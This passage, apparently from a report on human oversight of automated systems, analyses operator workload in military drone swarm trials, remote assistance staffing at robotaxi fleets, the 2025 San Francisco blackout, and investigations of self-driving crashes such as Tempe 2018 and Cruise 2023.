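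The vehicles did almost all the perceiving, which the organisers made easier by using printed square markers to stand for civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and high-value targets. A vehicle's camera read the marker, and software looked up its meaning in a list. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes or show the commander confidence estimates, and that either could add to the workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. The commander therefore used the software's reports to decide where to send vehicles and when to begin each phase.

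Two commanders took turns over the twelve shifts that produced data. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded speech. An algorithm used these and other measurements to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

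The algorithm classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about 3%. But on 16 November 2021, when visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch everything at once, and the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken overload came the next day, while the radio network was failing, and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

Much of the extra work came from unexpected problems. When many vehicles took off together, they blocked one another, and the commander had to nudge them or give them new orders. On 17 November, drones fell out of the sky during high winds, and colleagues pressed the commander to bring the others home. One commander felt most stretched when automatic vehicle selection was unusable and they had to pick each drone by hand. One shift mixed real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could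 have endangered the safety crew. The commander said "We were flying blind" about another point, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

This matches Bainbridge's account of automation, in which people get whatever the designer could not automate. She also worried that operators would be bored. The algorithm never classified either commander as underloaded, but these were busy exercises lasting a few hours, and a real patrol might consist mostly of waiting.

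The 3% figure also depends on some rough substitutions. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure the commander's visual workload. They instead used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That average does not rise when a display fills with icons, so the estimates may be too low at the busiest moments. Stress may also have made the estimates too high by raising the commander's heart rate. The commanders' ratings of their own workload averaged 33, well below the algorithm's average of about 47. These measures also would not detect bad decisions, which a person can make even when the workload is manageable.

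The figure of a hundred also needs qualifying. On the main days with one commander, the team had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles available and added simulated ones. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, including simulated ones, so they may not all have been moving at once. The team put out 140 physical vehicles on the final day, but two commanders shared them. One said sharing lowered the workload, while the other found that it raised the workload because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

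Both commanders had been on the project for four years and had helped develop the system, and they usually used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The study is therefore good evidence that an expert can direct a swarm of this size in a prepared town, but weak evidence about whether a newly trained soldier could. The radio link also failed repeatedly, even though nobody was jamming it.

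### The staff around the operator

Only the commander directed the swarm through the interface, but another team member sometimes told the commander which building to inspect or which part of the plan to start. A colleague elsewhere set up the dispatcher. Others watched for danger in the field and changed drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. A human "medic" walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that the simulated enemy had disabled.

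Northrop Grumman led the other OFFSET team. Taranta and colleagues, who worked on its system, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at the same final exercise. Over several exercises, the team settled into five roles, each covering about as much as one person could handle without overload:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the objectives and changes the plan, but does not directly command the vehicles |
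| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into orders to the swarm and reports what it finds |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and repairs faulty vehicles remotely |
| Field operations officer | Organises launch, recovery, maintenance and safety |
| Field support staff | Retrieve vehicles and prepare them for another flight |

The ratio of 174 to one counts only the swarm operator. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the equipment improves, which is plausible for battery changes. The split between commander and operator may last longer, because one person has to think about the mission while another works the interface. The health engineer's job is new, because the pilot of a single drone didn't have to manage communications for a hundred others. Drone operators in Ukraine also depend on a team, though they usually fly far fewer aircraft.

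### Soldiers and companies in 2025 and 2026

More recent military trials have used fewer drones, but in some of them ordinary soldiers have operated the drones. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory reported in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, which operators commanded as a group. The army is mainly interested in reconnaissance. In a related trial by British, American and Australian troops on Salisbury Plain in June, up to six drones at a time scanned areas that people chose, and the software sent pictures back to the user, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. The person in that trial decided where to look and shared the work of perception, because somebody still had to interpret the pictures.

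A trial with soldiers who did not build the system is a better test than one with its developers. Dstl's announcement shows that soldiers could fly the swarm for eight weeks, but it includes no figures on workload, missed objects or wrong orders, so it does not show how well they supervised the swarm.

Companies make larger claims in their announcements. Swarm Aero (2026) reports that one operator used its software at a US Navy event in Florida to direct seven types of uncrewed aircraft and vessels, from finding targets to live fire and checking the damage. All three shots hit, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a system that hits only half the time would hit three out of three in one of every eight such trials. The company describes the chain from sensing to attack as autonomous and does not specify whether the operator approved each shot, so readers cannot tell whether the operator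 made any decisions after the start.

### Orders through a language model

Plain-language orders could shorten interaction time. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* tested this with ten operators, including three experts and three novices. Each used four methods to command three simulated drones in ten disaster scenes, for a total of 400 runs. With the new method, the operator spoke or drew on an image, and a language model proposed a plan. The operator could read a short summary, the model's reasoning or the code, and the drones did not fly until the operator confirmed the plan. If the operator rejected it, for instance because of a sudden gust of wind, the model planned again.

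The language-model interface cut the time to complete a mission by about 64% and operators' workload scores by about 43% compared with conventional command interfaces, but it raised the success rate by only 7%. The operators set the goal, but they mostly confirmed the details instead of working them out. An operator can approve a bad plan, especially one presented as a tidy summary during an emergency, so the paper goes too far in arguing that confirmation completely removes the risk of errors by the language model during execution.

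In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the person does even less. They write one instruction saying what to look for, and the software plans and carries out the search with several drones. The drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. The paper leaves to future work a user study of planning time, workload and how well people detect errors. Such a study would also be useful for the irrigation mission that Iannoli and colleagues simulated, where a person reviewing the models' decisions might have caught their mistakes.

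### Approving or refusing a target

Trials with live weapons come closer to testing the decision to kill than rescue missions or trials with printed markers, which do not require that decision. At Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used software from the company Auterion to send three small attack drones against three separate targets. According to Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*, the operator designated the targets and authorised the attack, while the software handled navigation, coordination and the final approach.

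A drone may keep acting on that decision even after the operator can no longer change it. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) reports that each drone will keep trying to complete its task if it loses all contact with the operator. This makes the drones harder to jam, but nobody could then call one back.

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish trial of a single drone, not a swarm. The drone chose its target and bombed it, relying on a map that people had drawn. People therefore made their part of the decision beforehand, when they drew the map.

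Neither trial tested the operators' judgement very hard. Every target on a firing range is presumably permitted, so an operator who approves everything makes no mistakes. A harder test would include some targets that operators should refuse.

In two experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave random advice. When the advice contradicted their decisions, participants reversed them in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially. They had judged the images themselves before hearing the advice, so an operator who sees the software's label from the start and only has to confirm it might defer even more readily.

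The robot in those experiments was useless, whereas a real targeting system would presumably be right most of the time, which could make its mistakes harder to catch. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and five are wrong. An operator who approves them all is correct 95% of the time but stops none of the mistakes. An experiment therefore has to report how many wrong targets people refuse, separately from overall accuracy, and how that number changes when people have ten seconds per target instead of sixty. It should also report how many correct targets they refuse, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything could look careful.

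*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in crisis management, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, and whether they can contest its suggestions and override them. It leaves open how to present confidence scores so that they support human judgement rather than replace it. Researchers could compare operators who see only "military truck, 92%" with operators who also see the picture. They could also vary what happens to people who refuse to approve a target, since an officer whose superiors criticise every missed target may approve more targets. No simulation can reproduce the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone, and that knowledge might make a person more careful or just slower.

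## Staffing and help requests in working robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis, like drones, take up some of people's time, and Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on how much. Waymo reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Each week, its 3,000 cars were providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles.

### The most help that 70 agents can give

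These figures work out to about 43 cars per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides.

The real amount of help is lower, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Agents spend part of each shift waiting for requests, and some of their work has little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean or arranging a tow. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 1.8 minutes per ride is enough time for three or four answers, but the same staff could be giving only one answer every 50 rides. The 43 cars per agent is also an upper limit, because it includes cars that are parked or charging.

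The limit is still low enough to rule out continuous remote control. If the cars average 15 mph, including stops, four million miles take about 267,000 hours of driving. The agents' 11,760 hours would cover 4.4% of that. A comment published by Human Progress, a website about long-term improvements in living standards, is right on the narrow point that the staffing figures refute the idea that these are "just remote-controlled cars".

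At a San Francisco city hearing in March 2026, Waymo again gave a staffing figure of about 70, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The company does not appear to have published a newer figure since, though its fleet has grown. Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas with a Waymo service by September in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. In California alone, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week that month, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

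Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). If there were still 70 agents, that would be about 57 cars per agent. Keeping the February ratio with 20,000 cars would take about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, according to its letter to Senator Markey. Waymo didn't say in the letter by how much.

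### Cruise and the Chinese fleets

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was more open about this. It told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars had a remote assistance session every four to five miles, and that it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received help 2–4% of the time, and that many requests resolved themselves before a person looked. By then, regulators had withdrawn Cruise's permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company later stopped operating.

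Waymo has far more cars per agent than Cruise had, although Cruise's ratio may have counted only cars on the road. But 4.4% is above the top of Cruise's range, so the staffing figures don't prove that a Waymo car in 2026 needs help less often than a Cruise car did in 2023. It very probably does, after two more years of development, but only the number of requests could confirm that.

According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, but have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February. Because officials were worried about the jobs of millions of taxi drivers as well as safety, the ratio is poor evidence of how much help the cars needed. It fits the possibility, raised earlier as a test of the 1951 list by Fitts and colleagues, that people sometimes keep a task because the law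 requires it.

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Markey asked seven companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or trip, and in what share of them a person's input changed the car's plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help, according to Markey's office. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies". Waymo counts help requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, but treats the counts as a trade secret.

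May Mobility objected that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead people. The objection has some merit, because a car that rarely requests help may have excellent software or software that fails to detect situations it can't handle. A regulator that rewarded companies for low request rates might get more cars that fail to request help when they need it.

Waymo's main defence is that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. If so, the number of requests would overstate how much people contribute. Waymo could address this by also publishing how many requests agents answered and how many of those answers changed what the car did. The requests the car resolves itself are also likely to be the easier ones, so even a small remainder could include much of the hardest thinking.

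### Tesla's remote drivers in the crash reports

Crash reports can reveal some of what companies otherwise keep secret. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Each report combines fixed data fields with a written narrative.

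Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* reproduces a Tesla report on a crash in Austin in January 2026. The car had stopped, and the safety monitor on board asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over and drove straight ahead at about 9 mph into a temporary barricade at a building site. Nobody reported an injury. The data field for the automated driving system reads "Verified Engaged", although a person was driving according to the narrative.

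Before an earlier Austin crash, in July 2025, the car would not move forward. Electrek (2026) reports that the remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Both crashes happened at speeds within Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, so the limit makes a crash less harmful but does not prevent one.

These details became public only in May 2026. Until then, Tesla had asked the agency to redact parts of its reports as confidential business information, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla's report on a later crash in Houston was its first to list a remote driver in the operator-type field.

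In the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's reports from July 2025 to September 2026. A remote operator was driving in five of them, and in four of those the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Two of the five reports mention the remote operator only in the narrative, so a search of the data field alone would miss them. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

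Remote driving accounted for five of the 43 crashes, or about 12%. If it were no riskier per mile than the rest of the service, it would also have to account for about 12% of the miles. That is hardly believable, because Tesla describes it as a last resort at walking or jogging speeds. Remote driving is therefore almost certainly riskier per mile, though five crashes are too few to say how much. But operators take over where the software is already stuck, often close to the obstacle that stopped it, so the comparison doesn't show that the software would have done better in their place.

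Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving, as expected, since neither company allows it. Remote advice is harder to find in the reports. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the difference between advising and driving is smaller than companies suggest. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he says that an agent who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving. If the reports had a field for whether the car had recently received remote advice, the agency could check how often such help precedes a crash. The field would not capture wrong answers that cause no crash, like the one in Austin about the school bus.

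### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a human agent that it can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

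Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

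Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have gone ahead without such a stop, so the software handled dark signals in most cases.

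The filing also describes an exception to what Waymo told Markey about cars resolving their own requests. A car that has requested confirmation at a dark signal waits until an agent handles the request. A staffing plan based on ordinary days, when cars resolve most requests themselves, would therefore underestimate how many requests agents must answer during a blackout.

Outside experts at first suspected that the mobile network had failed and cut the cars off from their agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). CBS News also reports that cars lost contact when the network went down. Waymo instead attributes the delays to the backlog. The timing fits either explanation, because mobile masts with backup batteries could also have failed several hours into a power cut. Both problems may have contributed.

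### How the backlog reached the emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) compiles records from the city's dispatchers, firefighters and bus drivers. They reported 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

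An ambulance that set off for a call at 5:14 p.m. met a stopped Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called the company about it at 5:43 p.m. was still on hold ten minutes later. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

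When a car stops in front of a fire engine and its remote agents cannot move it, a firefighter has to work out how to get it out of the way. The figure of 70 agents does not include this work. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considers it a subsidy from the public to the companies. Some of the work of handling unexpected problems has moved from the driver to a remote centre, and when the centre cannot resolve a problem, part of that work passes to people who never agreed to do it.

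At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the totals three weeks later, but the city still did not have the location and duration of each stop, which it wanted for planning its response to the next emergency.

### Why a small overload makes a long queue

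An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose five agents handle confirmation requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer ten a minute. They answer requests in the order they arrive, and each car stays stopped until it gets its answer. On a normal day six requests arrive each minute, and the agents keep up easily.

Now suppose a blackout raises requests to 15 a minute, so the queue grows by five cars every minute. After four minutes, 20 cars are waiting, and a new request takes two minutes to reach an agent. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the wait is ten minutes. If requests then drop back to six a minute, the agents need another 25 minutes to clear the queue.

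In a real queue, a waiting car cannot reach another dark signal and request help there, which slows the queue's growth. But stopped cars also block streets, which creates new problems that other cars need help with. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent helps the second car in a line before the first, the second still cannot move, so answering requests in order of arrival may waste effort that better sorting would save.

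The slow clearing may help explain why the city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. It also shows the weakness of judging a fleet by cars per agent. One agent can serve 43 cars because they usually need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need the same help at once. Even if 70 agents had been on duty that day and worked only on the 829 cars in the affected area, each would have had about 12 cars, and those cars might have met another dark signal a few streets later.

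### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of help requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer confirmation requests. A sudden increase in requests about dark traffic signals also alerts staff so they can respond sooner. In the example above, halving the requests during the blackout to 7.5 a minute would prevent the queue from forming, without extra staff.

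The remedy also has the software judge more intersections alone, including some that agents used to judge one at a time. The company now decides where the blackout begins and ends for every car in the region, which no driver ever had to do. This is the kind of redistribution Hayles describes. A badly drawn region could affect hundreds of cars, rather than the one affected by an agent's wrong answer.

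Koopman thought the way Waymo ran the fleet was more to blame than the cars' software. He told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems, which by its own timeline would have been nearly an hour before it did. He also asked what would happen in an earthquake, and wanted Waymo to hold disaster drills with city officials.

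The criticism is fair, and the city's filing supports it. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The company therefore had some warning that its human support could fail under pressure. An alert about rising requests is a sensible answer to Koopman, as long as someone acts on it quickly. Zoox told Markey that it already monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

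Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that would require backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would make them safer. More staff would help with questions that only a person can answer, but Riggs has the better argument about dark traffic signals, because the cars had already crossed them thousands of times.

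Both views leave open where a car should wait for help. Smith has argued that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may be better described as Level 3 than Level 4. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for an acceptable stop. Under such a rule, long waits for help would still inconvenience passengers, but the waiting cars would be less likely to delay an ambulance.

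Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide rules on robotaxis at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The blackout remedy, marking a region as having no power, does not help cars stuck among crowds and closed streets, so this gridlock does not show that it failed.

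## Investigations of self-driving car failures

Fleet figures show how many cars stopped or asked for help, but they seldom show what a particular car detected or why it drove on. Investigators can often find this out by obtaining the car's logs and video. The fullest explanations so far are of two crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

### Tempe, 2018

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

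The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and from video of the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
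| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", predicts a collision and holds back its response for a second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Takes the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but kept changing how it classified her. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. A driver who had watched her for two seconds could have seen that she was walking into the lane, even without deciding whether she counted as a cyclist.

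Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake hard for things that were not there. During the delay, the software held back while it checked the hazard or the operator reacted. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash by then, the car would only sound an alert and slow gently. The engineers capped braking at 7 metres per second squared. Steady braking at that rate from 2.6 seconds before impact would have stopped the car well short of Herzberg. Even from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving.

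These choices left Vasquez to handle emergencies, and Uber's software alerted her a fifth of a second before the impact. The NTSB found that a television programme was streaming on her phone and that she had looked away from the road throughout the trip. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers seldom checked video of operators at work. The company depended on one person's constant attention, which vigilance studies had long shown to be unreliable.

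### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

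Vasquez's case fits the first half of this idea, at least in criminal law, since she was the only one convicted. Other institutions spread the blame more widely. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The NTSB listed the operator's inattention first in its statement of probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

The second half fits less well, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road. Her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages. That would shift some of the blame to Uber, but it would not mean that she lacked control. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which gave her a job people do badly and removed two of the safeguards against her mistakes. Elish's concept explains why only Vasquez ended up in court.

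To help settle how much control the operator of a self-driving car has, researchers could ask careful people to supervise a simulated car for a whole shift, without a phone, and count how many react in time to a pedestrian like Herzberg. If most failed, it would be hard to justify mainly blaming the operator, whereas the prosecution would look fairer if nearly all succeeded.

### San Francisco, 2023

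The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 was driverless, so there was no operator to blame. A Nissan with a human driver first hit the woman as she was crossing the street and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

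Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's behaviour. Their report, published in January 2024, traces the dragging to a perception error. The software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side. One camera still had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

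That mistake triggered the Cruise car's routine for minor collisions, which was to clear the lane. This is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. Engineers had chosen the routine long before the crash, and nobody judged whether it was suitable when a person had just disappeared under the car. The division of work failed in contingency handling, because a routine intended to make a crash safer caused further injury. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Unlike a driver, a remote worker cannot get out and look under the car.

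Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay where they were after certain collisions. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings but had connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging. The episode shows the risk of relying on the company under investigation for the recording, as investigators often do.

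### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus but then passed it. The bus was facing west on a five-lane street with no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, and the morning was clear and dry. According to the NTSB, the empty Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. While the Waymo waited for an answer about the bus's signals, another car passed it on the right. After the agent in Michigan answered "No", the Waymo drove on and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

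The software's perception was good enough for it to stop and ask a human agent the right question, and its first decision, to wait, was also correct. The agent mistakenly answered "No", so requesting help led to a worse result than waiting for the stop arms to fold away would have. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave that answer.

Although the companies assured Senator Markey that their cars disregard dangerous advice, this safeguard did not help here. The car could check that no child was in front of it, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child may run out at any moment.

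A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. A company could have a second agent confirm every "No" about a school bus, or have the car ignore a "No" while its own cameras detect a raised stop arm. Either safeguard would slightly delay some trips unnecessarily.

Elish's concept suggests that the agent might take the blame, but this is less likely than it was for Vasquez because the Texas rule makes the system's owner responsible.

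### A recall that fixed a different mistake

Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for passing school buses a month before the Austin incident. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a different failure from the one in that incident. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

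In those cases the car had usually perceived the bus and stopped or begun to stop, but then wrongly put one rule ahead of another. No person was involved in those decisions, whereas in January the car asked a human agent and acted on the answer. The two failures look the same to a bystander, but changing the software's priorities would not prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer.

According to the filing, the first known case was on 22 September 2025. Waymo's safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix, which reached every car between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. An officer can correct a human driver's misunderstanding of a rule at the roadside, but Waymo's cars all had the same error until its engineers found it and changed the software.

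The Austin school district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it had done so, citing a letter that listed 19 incidents. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo refused the district's request because it believed the software now performed better than human drivers. The district reported five more incidents in November. Some may have involved cars that did not yet have the software fix, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

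That explanation does not account for later cases. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. A full school year without citations would be good evidence of improvement, at least where cameras or police are present.

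Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo claims that its cars break them less often than humans do. People often break this rule too, as the drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January did, but one morning on one street is too little evidence to compare the rates. Austin's buses carry cameras that record every illegal pass, by human drivers and self-driving cars alike. If the district and Waymo also counted how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus, they could calculate both rates.

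A reader of Koopman's newsletter objected that worse behaviour in a few rare situations might be worth accepting if self-driving cars prevent many more deaths and injuries overall. This is a strong argument against banning the cars altogether, but Waymo could have kept most of the benefit while avoiding school streets for a couple of hours a day.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin incident, another empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and ran across the road between it and the large Chevrolet in front. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost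 immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The car detected the girl and braked without human involvement, and a remote agent could not have helped in time. Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's fast braking spared her a much worse injury.

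However, the comparison covers only what happens after the emergency begins. A cautious driver who knew the school might have slowed down earlier, expecting children to run between the waiting cars. The Waymo's speed of 17 mph was well within the 25 mph limit on that stretch, but the road's 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact. A model of braking cannot show whether 17 mph was sensible there at half past eight in the morning. The NTSB is still investigating and has not named a probable cause.

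After the collision, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. A driver would also have made the call, and could have got out to look after the girl. The agent was in another state and had to leave that to people already on the street.

The order of events was also safer than in the Cruise crash. The Waymo stopped in its lane and moved only when a person directed it, whereas the Cruise car moved because of a rule its engineers had written in advance. A stopped car can block traffic for a while, but that matters little when somebody may be lying underneath it.

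### Closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks on freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed for the resulting recall, lists one case on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where the cars passed signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the software may not have recognised the roadworks, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard.

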